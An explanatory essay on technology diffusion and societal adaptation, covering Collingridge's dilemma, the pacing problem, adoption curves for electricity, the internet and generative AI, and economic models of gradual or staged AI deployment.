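# How the speed and visibility of a technology's spread affect society's ability to adapt

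## What do speed, visibility and adaptation mean here?

Diffusion is the spread of a technology among the people, firms or countries that could use it. As a technology spreads, society usually changes too. Legislatures pass laws, insurers set terms, parents make household rules, and engineers add safety devices. People often say that this adjustment goes better when the technology spreads slowly and visibly. Their reasoning is that early users run into problems while few people use the technology, outsiders notice, and somebody has time to write a rule or design a fix before everyone depends on it.

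AI developers now base part of their strategy on this idea. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, argued that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI, which it describes as AI systems "generally smarter than humans") gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), it listed giving society time to adapt among its reasons for iterative deployment, its name for releasing a series of steadily stronger models. OpenAI also earns money from releasing models, which is a reason to check its argument but not evidence that the argument is false. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, argues for slowing the technology itself, partly to give the public time to deliberate.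 The research group Forethought argues in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that if AI progress becomes very fast, there will be no time for slow trial and error.

All of these arguments use "slow", "visible" and "adapt" as if each meant one thing.

### Three speeds

A technology can improve quickly, win users quickly, or change people's lives quickly without doing all three. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan separates four stages for AI. The first is methods and capabilities, such as large language models. The second is products, such as a code editor with AI built in. The third is early adoption, when individuals start making simple apps for themselves, and the fourth is adaptation. He stresses the large gap between models and products. In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI similarly expected capabilities to improve rapidly while daily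 life would feel "surprisingly constant".

Adoption can be measured in more than one way. The adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country. Intensity of use is how much adopters use the technology. A family that drives only on Sundays and a salesman who drives all week both count as adopters, but the salesman accounts for much more of the traffic, exhaust and accidents.

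A technology's effects can appear on a different schedule from its adoption. Some harms trail adoption because they build up with use. Exhaust from a few hundred cars is a nuisance on one street, while exhaust from millions changes a city's air. But a harm that needs only one determined user, such as a criminal with a powerful hacking tool, can arrive when adoption has barely begun.

Proposals to "slow AI down" mostly concern its improvement. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. (Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.) OpenAI's November 2026 proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls for limits on how capable AI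 becomes relative to people, more than on how fast it improves. Neither approach would by itself slow the uptake of models already on sale. Helen Toner, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, looks instead at the time between the first demonstration of an AI capability and the point at which it becomes widely accessible, which she called an "adaptation buffer" in a podcast interview (The Cognitive Revolution, *Helen Toner*).

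### Visible to whom?

Visibility of use is how easily outsiders can learn that a technology exists, who uses it and for what. Visibility of harm is how easily they can notice damage and trace it to the technology. The two can differ widely, as they did with the car. In the late 1920s, anyone on an American street could see the cars and the people they hit, but had no way of seeing the harm from leaded petrol.

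*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes a usual pattern in which the benefits of an innovation tend to be expected, concrete, immediate and private, while its harms tend to be unexpected, diffuse, delayed and shared. For example, a buyer knows what a new product does for her, but the damage may fall years later on people who never bought it.

Visibility also varies between groups. Users may notice a side effect without knowing that thousands of others have it. Regulators may hold confidential filings that the public never sees. When a company uses an AI model internally before release, its staff know what the model can do, but customers, regulators and competitors may not. Full publication informs all of them, but competitors may copy what they learn. Amodei's plan therefore includes a narrower arrangement in which outside evaluators get access much like an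 employee's and report incidents.

Even a harm under official study can stay hidden if too few people study it. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, note that the leading scientific authority on environmental lead in the 1930s produced findings that established a mistaken threshold for safe exposure. A harm that everyone sees may still be no one's responsibility to address. Car deaths provoked outrage in the United States in the early twentieth century, but Braun and Randell (2025) find that the deaths became a public health issue only in the late 1950s and early 1960s.

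### Forms of adaptation

Adaptation here means the changes by which a society adjusts to a technology. They come in several forms, all of them familiar from daily life:

- law, such as a speed limit outside a school;
- norms, such as the expectation that people silence their phones in a cinema;
- institutions, such as the office that examines learner drivers;
- skills, such as an employee's ability to recognise a fraudulent email;
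- technical defences, such as the seatbelt.

OpenAI also uses the example of cars in *Built for broad benefit*, arguing that cars became broadly beneficial only because societies built systems around them.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation more strictly, as reducing the expected harm from AI while holding fixed which capabilities exist and how far they have spread. Withholding a model or releasing it in stages therefore does not count. This restriction is useful for testing the popular claim that slower spread leads to better adaptation, because the claim would be true by definition if delaying a release counted as adaptation.

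Bernardi and colleagues then sort measures by the point at which each one interrupts the harm. For example, a company whose staff might be targeted by an AI-written email scam can keep their contact details private, which makes the scam harder to attempt. It can also train employees and flag suspicious messages, so that an attempt is more likely to fail. If a thief gets in anyway, false documents planted on the server make the stolen files less useful. Some adaptation happens without a plan, as when pedestrians become more careful, but they think it usually benefits from deliberate effort. They credit speed limits and road safety campaigns with part of the fall in British pedestrian deaths.

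Regulatory lag, the time between a stated starting point, such as first use or first warning, and a binding rule, is by itself a poor test of whether society has adapted in time. A quick rule can miss the danger. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, feared that AI laws in 2023 and 2024 would have given companies paperwork and might have left the worst risks untouched, because nobody knew what form the risks would take. A late rule can be good enough if the damage heals. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that societies put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up, and counts this as a success only if nature is forgiving and nothing collapses in the meantime. A sensible standard is that a measure comes in time if it reduces the harm and takes hold before serious damage becomes irreversible and before dependence on the technology puts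 the measure out of reach. Deaths that occur before the measure takes hold are irreversible damage, whereas a polluted river may still recover.

### Collingridge's dilemma of control

The best-known account of why societies miss that moment comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Croy (1996) sets out his argument in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them and be able to change it. Early on, they can change it but don't know enough to justify doing so. By the time they know, change is slow and expensive.

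Collingridge used the car as his example. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution, the lead or the effects on social life. Those effects are now well known, but the system has become very hard to change.

The difficulty grows because technologies become entrenched. Other things come to depend on them, until changing one means changing many. ACOLA's *Locked into the car* (2018), from Australia's learned academies, describes how mass adoption, together with roads, car parks and repair shops, locked the car in. People who make their living from a product, or have arranged their lives around it, will also defend it.

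*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) rightly notes that Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable. Many readers take it as a reason to despair or to control everything early, but he drew neither conclusion. He gave up on prediction and, following the philosopher Karl Popper, treated error as unavoidable, so he preferred decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is "corrigible" in his sense if people can discover a mistake quickly and at little expense, and if the mistake does only minor damage that they can repair at little expense.

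In practice this means keeping several technical options open, favouring many small units over a few giant ones, and choosing low fixed costs when nobody knows what a remedy would cost. Collingridge distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, high capital needs and specialised infrastructure. His cases included nuclear power, prefabricated high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. He also described a trap in energy planning. Planners forecast high growth in demand and build power stations to meet it, then consumers adjust to the plentiful supply and make the forecast come true.

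His definition of corrigibility connects the two halves of the popular claim, visibility and speed. People can discover a mistake quickly only if its harm is visible, and they can repair it cheaply only if the technology is not yet entrenched. Slow spread may or may not prevent entrenchment.

### What the critics add

Croy objects that Collingridge rejected prediction but still needed it, because flexibility costs money and somebody must decide how much to buy. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. Croy more modestly advises always including some easily corrected options among the alternatives under development. He also doubts that ignorance is ever as complete as the dilemma suggests. People in 1990 could forecast the consequences of a new electric car far better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the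 car.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* takes that doubt further. New machines often cause harm in familiar ways, such as through smoke or toxic waste, which chemists already understand. In such cases, early ignorance is much smaller than Collingridge supposed. Civil aviation and nuclear power are harder to analyse but easier to control, because the danger is concentrated in relatively few facilities run by competent organisations. The article finds that the prospects for control are worst where the mechanism of harm is new, where the risk depends on how people respond to the technology, or where the capability is broad and hard to define. AI seems to fit all three descriptions, at least in part.

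Genus and Stirling find that writers on responsible innovation constantly cite the dilemma but rarely engage with the remedies. They also criticize Collingridge himself, who wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say but never explained how to identify them or how they could prevail against powerful firms and ministries. The word "control" suggests that someone is in charge, when in fact groups with unequal power compete to shape the technology. They add that small, reversible steps are poorly suited to problems such as climate change, which call for large and urgent ones. They propose more democratic accountability, but concede that later scholars still struggle to say how to achieve it. This is a serious gap in the popular claim, because "society" does not adapt as one body, and a harm may be visible to people who have no power to stop it.

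Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, show that Collingridge's dilemma rests on separate assumptions about time, knowledge and power. They also remark that Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean, so anyone who tests the dilemma against history has to decide which dates count as each.

### The pacing problem

Writers on technology law often mention a second difficulty, the pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than legal institutions can. Amodei says that Congress may need several years to act, and that in that time AI can go from a toy to something enormously powerful.

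The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma are easy to conflate. *The Moral Check* (2026) cites Collingridge as a source for the "classical pacing problem" and then treats the lag in regulation as an instance of his dilemma. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) keeps them apart and says that the pacing problem compounds the dilemma, which is the better reading. A parliament that could pass any law overnight would have no pacing problem, but in a technology's early years it still would not know which law to pass. A parliament with perfect foresight that needed ten years for every bill might still act too late.

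The two problems have different remedies. Society can address the pacing problem by speeding up institutions or slowing down the technology. The dilemma requires earlier knowledge of harm, or a technology that stays easy to change. By Amodei's account, Anthropic's policy began with the shortage of knowledge. In 2025 the company backed laws requiring AI developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, so that evidence could guide stricter rules later. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules, with mandatory testing and the power to block a release. He also worried that policymakers' first steps were at least a year behind the technology, which is an example of the pacing problem.

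### Time to learn and time to entrench

Slow spread helps with the pacing problem because it gives legislatures more time. Its effect on Collingridge's dilemma is uncertain, because people come to depend on a technology during the same years in which they learn about it. Collingridge called time a "powerful closer of options". Americans had decades to study the effects of the car, but during that time they also built the roads and car parks that made it so hard to change.

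How much slow adoption helps depends on how the harm becomes visible. If a product causes an illness that takes twenty years to appear, slow adoption helps a great deal, because fewer people will have used the product by the time doctors see the first cases. But some harms, such as congestion and smog, appear only once use is heavy. Slow adoption then delays their discovery, so suppliers and workers have longer to become dependent on the product, and users have longer to form habits around it, before anyone has a reason to object.

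Delay can also help those who want to control a technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that advocates of pollution control often lose the first round or two and do better later. As the number of cars or factories grows, it becomes harder to call the damage trivial. Engineers also develop cheaper ways to reduce it, so the claim that control is impossible becomes less convincing.

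## How fast have technologies spread, and is the pace rising?

Most technologies spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, so a graph of the share of people using one looks like a stretched letter S. The economist Zvi Griliches gave this pattern its standard mathematical form, the logistic curve, in a 1957 study of farmers' switch to hybrid corn in the American Midwest. He fitted the curve to the share of corn land planted with hybrid seed.

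### The S-shaped curve

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a study for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), give the formula. In slightly simpler notation it is:

Y(t) = M / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Y(t) is the share that has adopted by year t, and M is the ceiling, the share that will ever adopt. In year t₀ adoption reaches half the ceiling and grows fastest. The parameter k sets the speed. Regions can differ in t₀, k and M, so one may start later, climb more slowly or level off lower than another.

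On a logistic curve, the speed parameter k determines how long adoption takes to climb from 10% to 90%. If everyone eventually adopts, so that M is 100%, the ratio of adopters to non-adopters rises from 1 to 9 at the start of that climb to 9 to 1 at the end, an 81-fold increase. The ratio grows exponentially at rate k, so the climb takes ln(81)/k years, or about 4.39/k. That is 14.6 years when k = 0.3 and 4.4 years when k = 1.

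By the same calculation, a technology takes ln(11)/k years to go from 1% to 10%, or eight years when k is 0.3, and another 7.3 years to reach 50%. A government that starts paying attention at 10%, when the technology begins to look important, has therefore missed about half of the time between 1% and 50%.

Economists disagree about why adoption follows an S-curve. In epidemic models, people adopt after learning from existing users, so adoption speeds up as the number of users grows, then slows when few non-users remain. In rank models, firms differ in characteristics such as size and skills, and each adopts once the technology is worth having for that firm. Visible use speeds up diffusion in epidemic models but matters much less in rank models.

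### Four technologies in the United States

Electricity spread slowly at first. The Census Bureau's *History and the Census* dates the first commercial central power station in the United States to September 1882, when Thomas Edison's Pearl Street Station began supplying 59 customers in New York. According to the teaching notes *The System Builders*, 8% of homes had electricity in 1907, 16% in 1912 and 34.7% in 1920. Shmoop's *The 1920s Statistics*, a study guide, gives 35% for 1920 and 68% for 1929. If adoption rose evenly between those dates, electricity reached 10% of homes in about 1908, some 26 years after Pearl Street opened, and 50% in about 1924, roughly 16 years later.

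A symmetric curve would then have reached 90% in about 1940, but the 1940 census found electric lights in only 78.7% of occupied homes. Farms held the figure down, as only 2% of them had electricity in 1920 and 9% in 1929. According to WTOP's *America 250* (2026), private utilities concentrated on cities, and rural America had to wait for a 1936 federal law. Nearly every home had electricity by 1955.

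The internet spread much faster. The share of Americans online rose from 20% in 1997 to 60% in 2002, according to International Telecommunication Union figures used in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024). A logistic curve through those two points has a k of about 0.36 and takes about six years to go from 10% to 50%.

Less can be concluded from the published figures for the car and the smartphone. Tech Brew's *Tech adoption rates keep getting steeper* (2019) says the car took 74 years to go from about 10% to 90% of households. Halving that to estimate the time from 10% to 50% would assume that both halves of the climb took equally long, which was not true of electricity. The smartphone took about eight years to reach 10%, according to PhoneArena's *U.S. smartphone adoption is faster than any other major technology shift*. The Pietist Schoolman's *The Spread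 of Technology since 1900* (2012), a historian's blog post, cites a study that put smartphone adoption at 50% in 2012.

| Technology | Known points on the curve | Years from 10% to 50% | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity (homes) | 8% in 1907, 16% in 1912, 35% in 1920, 68% in 1929 | About 16 (1908 to 1924) | *The System Builders*; Shmoop |
| Car (households) | 10% to 90% in 74 years | No reliable figure | Tech Brew |
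| Internet (people) | 20% in 1997, 60% in 2002 | About 6, from the logistic formula | Bick and colleagues |
| Smartphone (US market) | 10% after about 8 years, 50% in 2012 | No reliable figure | PhoneArena; The Pietist Schoolman |

Dates like these are accurate to within a few years at best. The best-known chart of such curves, Our World in Data's *Share of United States households using specific technologies* (2017), combines more than a dozen sources, from a 1942 study of transport and building to market research firms' records.

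IVF would not appear on such a chart. More than four decades after the first IVF birth, in 1978, it accounts for only about 3% of births in Britain and slightly fewer in the United States. Nearly everyone has heard of it, but most couples do not need it, so it can account for only a small share of births. Its use would look far higher as a share of couples who cannot conceive without help, so the choice of denominator can determine whether a technology looks marginal or common.

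### From one country to another

Household curves describe diffusion within one country. To compare countries, economists usually start with the adoption lag. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2006) studied 19 technologies in 21 countries and linked long lags mainly to low education and little openness to trade. The version they published in 2010 covered 15 technologies in 166 countries, with an average lag of 45 years.

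Fink and his co-authors extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries, adding mobile networks, electric vehicles, and wind and solar power. They found an average lag of 41 years, falling from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. In their regression, the lag is about 1.1% shorter for each year later that a technology was invented, so a technology invented a century after another would reach new countries in about a third of the time.

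The average lag varies widely by technology. It was 49 years for electricity, 39 for cars, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. But it was 56 years for solar power and 37 for electric vehicles, although both are newer than the car by the study's dating. Differences between technologies explain about twice as much of the variation in lags as differences between countries.

The trend's direction is believable, but its size is less certain. The study includes only two technologies invented after 2000, 3G and 4G. Their average lags are 7 and 2 years, which are hard to reconcile with the headline figure of 15 years. A simple average over all the technologies invented since 1950 is about 17 years.

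The data also understate the lags for recent technologies. 4G began in 2009 and the data end in 2023, so no country can show a lag of more than 14 years, and countries still without 4G are left out of the average. Steamships have been around for two centuries, so their average can include much longer lags. The mobile figures count everyone who lives within reach of a network, including people without a phone. Fink and colleagues could use only 57% of their estimates because the rest were implausible or imprecise. For 2G, they kept 23 of 110 countries.

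### Use can keep growing after adoption stops

A country can also adopt a technology early but use it very little. Across the technologies in the WIPO study, developing economies use them about 53% as intensively as advanced economies do. For cars, the figure is about a quarter.

Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, examined about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries and found that a technology's spread no longer follows a logistic curve once the data include how much each adopter uses it. The share of adopters has to level off because it cannot exceed 100%, but use per adopter can keep growing as people find new purposes for what they already have and buy more machines that rely on it.

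Use of a technology can keep growing after nearly everyone has adopted it. Nearly all American homes had electricity by 1955, and almost the only new adopters after that were newly built homes. Yet residential consumption nearly quadrupled, from about 122 billion kilowatt-hours in 1955 to 453 billion in 1970, according to the Census Bureau's *Use of Electric Energy*.

Economists therefore use a different curve for intensity. In its basic form it is:

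log(output) = β₁ + β₂t + β₃ ln(t − τ − β₄)

Here τ is the year of invention and β₄ is the delay before the technology reaches a country, so t − τ − β₄ is the time since it arrived. Output rises steeply just after arrival, then settles into steady growth with no ceiling. A longer delay moves the curve to the right, while less intensive use (a lower β₁) moves it down. Two countries that adopt a technology in the same year can therefore have a large and permanent gap in output.

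Intensity of use is often more useful than adoption for judging whether society has time to adapt, because traffic and exhaust, for example, can grow rapidly even after car adoption has levelled off.

### Generative AI

Generative AI means systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request. The best long-running data on its use in the United States come from the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of adults aged 18 to 64. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports that 44.6% used generative AI for any purpose in the third quarter of 2024 and 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. Use passed 50% in the second quarter of 2025, about two and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

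Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026), an adoption monitor last updated on 18 November, also reports that 62% of working-age adults were using AI in May 2026. The monitor draws on the same researchers' work, so the matching figure is not independent confirmation. Nearly 90% of users use these tools every week, but only a quarter, or about 15% of working-age adults, use them every day.

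Other surveys give quite different answers. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), 38% of employed adults surveyed in February 2026 said they used chatbots for tasks at work. Love's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* reports a much higher figure from Gallup. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), based on a November 2025 poll of 1,090 adults, 45% said they never used AI at work and 23% said they used it daily. That daily figure is well above the roughly 15% that the Stanford monitor implies for use of any kind half a year later. Stanford's researchers also note that Hartley and co-authors' series shows use at work falling, while Gallup's and Bick's show it rising.

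Surveys also disagree about how fast weekly use is growing. PPC Land's *65% of Americans now use AI weekly* (2026) reports a rise from 52% in February to 65% in May, based on figures from the pollster Edison Research. In roughly the same quarter, the Real-Time Population Survey found a rise of only four points in use of any frequency. Edison Research's *AI Usage in America* (2026) describes a sample of about 1,000 adults, so each figure could be off by about three points by chance. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a 13-point rise, but the Real-Time Population Survey, which has a larger sample and shows slower growth, is the safer guide. Ipsos' *Generative AI use is getting more mainstream in America* found that frequent use of chatbot-like tools was flat.

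Part of the disagreement comes from researchers counting different units. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three measures from the end of 2025. About 18% of firms had adopted AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI for work, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. All three can be true at once. If a town has one factory of 1,000 workers and nine shops of five workers each, and only the factory buys an AI system, then 10% of the town's firms have adopted AI but 96% of its workers are at an adopting firm. Many of those workers may never use it. Allen thinks differences in what is counted matter most, but also mentions the wording of questions, how much use people think is worth reporting, managers who don't know what their staff do, and people giving the answer they think sounds best.

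Whether a survey covers workers or firms can change which region appears to be ahead in AI use. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* that surveys of workers show more AI use in the United States than in Europe, while surveys of firms show the opposite. But the survey of executives in Stanford's monitor puts American firms first, so results also differ among surveys of firms.

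Even the best series has been revised. In their working paper, Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated overall use of generative AI in late 2024 at 39.6%. The published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* puts it at 45%. The working paper also found that AI had spread at work about as fast as the personal computer, while the published version finds that it spread faster.

Chat logs from AI companies cannot give an adoption rate, because they contain nothing about people who don't use AI. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, also found that their survey and studies of chat logs from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed poorly about which tasks people use AI for. The correlation between any two of the four sources was below 0.4. The software that sorts the logs has the text of a chat but usually not the user's job, so it counts both a lawyer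 polishing a contract and a scientist polishing a paper as editing written materials. It put more than 15% of OpenAI's chats in that category, though the task belongs to the occupations of only 2.4% of workers.

### Is the pace rising?

There is good evidence for the popular claim that technologies are spreading faster. Landline telephones took about 45 years to go from 5% to 50% of the American market, while mobile phones took seven, according to a comparison cited in Cult of Mac's *Touch Tablet On Track to be Fastest-Spreading Technology in History*. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* reports that the telegraph and the car took around four decades to reach countries around the world, while ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days.

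How fast a technology appears to have spread depends partly on the start date. Bick, Blandin and Deming count from the first mass-market product, using the IBM PC in 1981 for computers, the opening to commercial traffic in 1995 for the internet, and ChatGPT in 2022 for generative AI. They chose these dates partly by asking ChatGPT. But three popular home computers went on sale in 1977. Counting from then, 1984, when 25% of workers used a computer, was the technology's seventh year instead of its third. The WIPO researchers date the internet from 1983, by which count it would have reached 20% in year 14 instead of year 2. Counting from ChatGPT's release likewise leaves out the years when developers built earlier language models and sold them to a much smaller public.

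Measuring the time from 10% to 50% adoption avoids the need for a date of invention. Electricity took about 16 years and the internet about six. Generative AI must have taken less than three years, unless more than a tenth of adults were already using it before ChatGPT. By this measure, each of these three technologies spread faster than the one before. Much of the difference between an "instant" technology and a slow one can also lie in the years before 10%, when few people were paying attention.

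Cost and infrastructure explain a good deal of the rest. A family could not have electricity until a company ran a cable to the house. The economist Mark Perry's blog post *Smart Phones and Tablets Might Be Spreading Faster Than Any Technologies* (2012) quotes a magazine article that attributes the slow spread of electricity and landlines to such "last mile" problems. ChatGPT needed no new cable, because its users already owned a computer or phone and paid for an internet connection. According to the WIPO report, technologies that run on existing infrastructure spread quickly, while those that need new networks, such as electric vehicles with their charging stations, still face long delays. Genetically modified crops still take about 16.5 years on average to get from discovery to regulatory approval.

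In the working paper's figures, 27% of workers used generative AI on the job two years after ChatGPT's release, and 25% used a computer on the job three years after the IBM PC's. Outside work, the figures were 34% and 5%. In 1984, families had to buy their own home computers, while office workers used ones their employers had bought. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people or institutions now adopt everything faster. Free software spreads very fast over networks that earlier generations took decades to build, but a new kind of power plant or vehicle can still take a working lifetime to spread.

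Early users of electricity also committed to more than early users of AI do. Their houses stayed wired, and they bought lamps and appliances that ran only on electricity, whereas someone who tries a free chatbot can stop the next day. A programmer who works with generative AI all day and a teacher who asks it for a quiz once a month would both answer yes to the survey question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* estimates that generative AI assisted between 1% and 7% of all work hours in late 2024, when 45% of adults used it.

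In 2026, Bick and colleagues still described AI use at work as widespread but shallow. They showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which they used AI for. More than 20% of workers used AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70% did in only one out of six. AI use did not exceed 70% for any task. According to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by at least half of the workers who do them. In Stanford's monitor, executives in most of the countries covered expect their firms to use generative AI less over the next three years.

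For Collingridge's dilemma, how much people depend on a technology matters more than how many have tried it. Measured by dependence, AI and electricity have spread at much more similar speeds than the adoption curves suggest, though the gap may widen. Bick and his co-authors find that experienced users apply AI to more tasks, and that people whose main tasks suit it tend to use it for their other tasks as well. They suggest that learning the tool takes a one-time effort, after which workers can easily apply it to more tasks. If they are right, dependence could deepen quickly among existing users while the headline adoption rate barely moves.

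## When does slower or more visible spread help, in theory?

Slowing a technology down makes people wait longer for its benefits, so the delay is worthwhile only if something useful happens in the extra time. Economists have modelled two possibilities. Society may find out whether the technology is dangerous, or it may have more time to adjust to a disruption that everyone already expects. Most of the models are about AI, but much of their logic applies to other technologies.

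### A pilot that may miss the harm

An invented example shows how learning can make a delay worthwhile. A government is deciding whether to allow a new product that has a 20% chance of being harmful. The product is worth +10 to society if it is safe and −60 if it is harmful. Approving it immediately is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4 on average, so the government should refuse.

Suppose the government can run a small pilot first. If the product is harmful, the pilot detects this with probability q, and the government goes ahead unless it learns of harm. The plan is then worth:

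8 − 12(1 − q)

The 8 is the expected gain from a safe product, and 12(1 − q) is the expected loss from a harmful one that the pilot misses. With a perfect pilot (q = 1), the plan is worth 8. It breaks even at q = 1/3, when a clean result lowers the probability of harm from 20% to one in seven. At q = 0, the pilot cannot detect harm, so the plan is worth −4, the same as approving the product without a pilot, even if the pilot runs for ten years.

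A pilot can do harm if people trust it too much. If officials believe that q is 1/2 when it is 0, they will approve the product after a clean result, expecting a gain of 2, but will lose 4 on average. Without the pilot, they would have refused it and lost nothing.

The formula leaves out the benefits that people lose during the pilot. If those benefits are worth 1, the pilot needs at least a 5/12 chance (about 42%) of detecting harm, instead of 1/3.

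*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) presents a full model of such a pilot, which it calls beta testing. The chance that the pilot produces information is (n/κ)^α, where n is the number of test users, κ is the number that would make this certain, and α is below 1. Each added tester therefore raises the chance by less than the one before. If α were 1/2, a pilot with a ninth of the κ users would have a one-in-three chance of producing information.

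The best policy in the model has two stages. The regulator first chooses between immediate release and a limited test, then uses any test results to decide whether to approve the product or withdraw it. A tax on the damage works less well when developers are more optimistic than the regulator, because they expect to pay very little tax.

### Learning as time passes

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how fast a whole economy should switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may lead to a disaster. If the disaster happens, some industries using the technology will be unable to switch back. They give the example of schools, which might be unable to abandon chatbots even after it became clear that the chatbots harmed learning.

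Nobody knows in advance whether a technology will cause a disaster, but each year without one makes a disaster less likely. The best plan is to adopt it first in the industries where a disaster would do the least damage, then in others as confidence in its safety grows.

Let μ be the probability that a disaster will eventually happen, given that none has happened yet. It falls over time according to:

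dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

Here λ is the rate at which the disaster arrives if there is going to be one. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, μ starts at 20% and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8%, and after 40 it falls to about 3%.

An industry should switch to the new technology once:

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη [ Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N) ]

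Q_N and Q_O are the qualities of the new and old technologies, which improve at rates g_N and g_O. The new technology's output in the industry is αQ_N, and after a disaster it does δQ_N of damage there each year. η is the probability that the industry cannot switch back, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future. The left side is what the industry gains this year by switching. The right side is the chance of being caught by a disaster this year, multiplied by the loss from being stuck with the technology from then on.

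The best path is gradual and typically convex, with adoption starting slowly and then accelerating. The damage that society can accept in the next industry is roughly proportional to 1/μ, so a fall in μ from 4% to 2% opens up about twice as many industries to the technology as a fall from 8% to 4%. Ordinary diffusion follows an S-curve, so it slows near the end. The convex shape comes partly from assuming that industries differ in how much damage they would suffer. If they differ mainly in how much they would gain, learning pushes the path towards a concave shape, in which adoption slows over time.

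Acemoglu and Lensman's most surprising result is that a faster-improving technology can call for slower adoption. One reason is that they assume a more capable technology does more damage when something goes wrong. The other is that a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. At their discount rate of 4%, a stream of benefits growing at 2.6% a year is worth about 71 times the first year's benefits, while one growing at 3.8% is worth 500 times. Waiting a year forgoes only a small part of either total, but irreversible damage grows and accumulates in the same way as the benefits, so the total damage is far greater at the higher growth rate.

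In one theoretical example, full adoption takes about 40 years for a technology growing at 2.6% and almost 60 years for one growing at 3.8%. According to the formula, adoption of the faster-growing technology should start earlier, in about year 9 rather than year 18, because it soon outperforms the old technology. The slower-growing technology overtakes it in adoption in about year 22.

These durations depend heavily on the chosen numbers. A growth rate of 3.8% is very close to the 4% discount rate, and as the two converge, the best level of adoption falls to zero. The time a disaster takes to appear matters even more, because a society that would find out quickly about a problem has much less reason to go slowly. If a disaster took two years on average to appear instead of 20, with everything else unchanged, the formula would give full adoption in under 12 years at 2.6% growth.

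The surprising result also reverses if the damage is small compared with what the technology produces. Faster growth then calls for faster adoption, though it still helps to adopt somewhat gradually. But if there is any chance that the damage will turn out to be large, society should wait longer, even if the expected damage is small.

Private firms adopt too fast in this model because they bear only part of the damage. Industries may also adopt the technology in the wrong order. Disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A uniform tax can slow adoption but cannot change the order, so Acemoglu and Lensman also consider keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen.

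### Learning by using the technology

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same rate however many industries use the technology. They defend this as a simplification, since people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, but they accept that early adoption might speed up learning. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that the optimal rate of adoption depends heavily on this assumption. He contrasts "lab learning", which needs time but no adoption, with learning by doing, which needs real use.

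Suppose that the +10 and −60 in the invented example are now yearly amounts, and that any harm appears only under full use but is certain to appear within a year of it. If the government can withdraw the product after a year, it loses 4 on average in the first year. In the second year it keeps the product only if the product is safe, which adds 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. The total is +4 before discounting, so the government should launch at once. If it cannot withdraw the product, it loses 4 on average in both years and should not launch at all.

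Gans compares first-period adoption with what it would be if nobody could learn anything. In his table, an optimist is someone who expects the benefits to exceed the harm, given what is known at the start.

| How society learns | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By deploying | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists may adopt faster |
| By waiting | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly; no change for pessimists |

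A pessimist who would otherwise reject the technology may accept a little irreversible adoption to learn about its risks, unless the risk looks so high that even finding no harm would not justify adopting it more widely.

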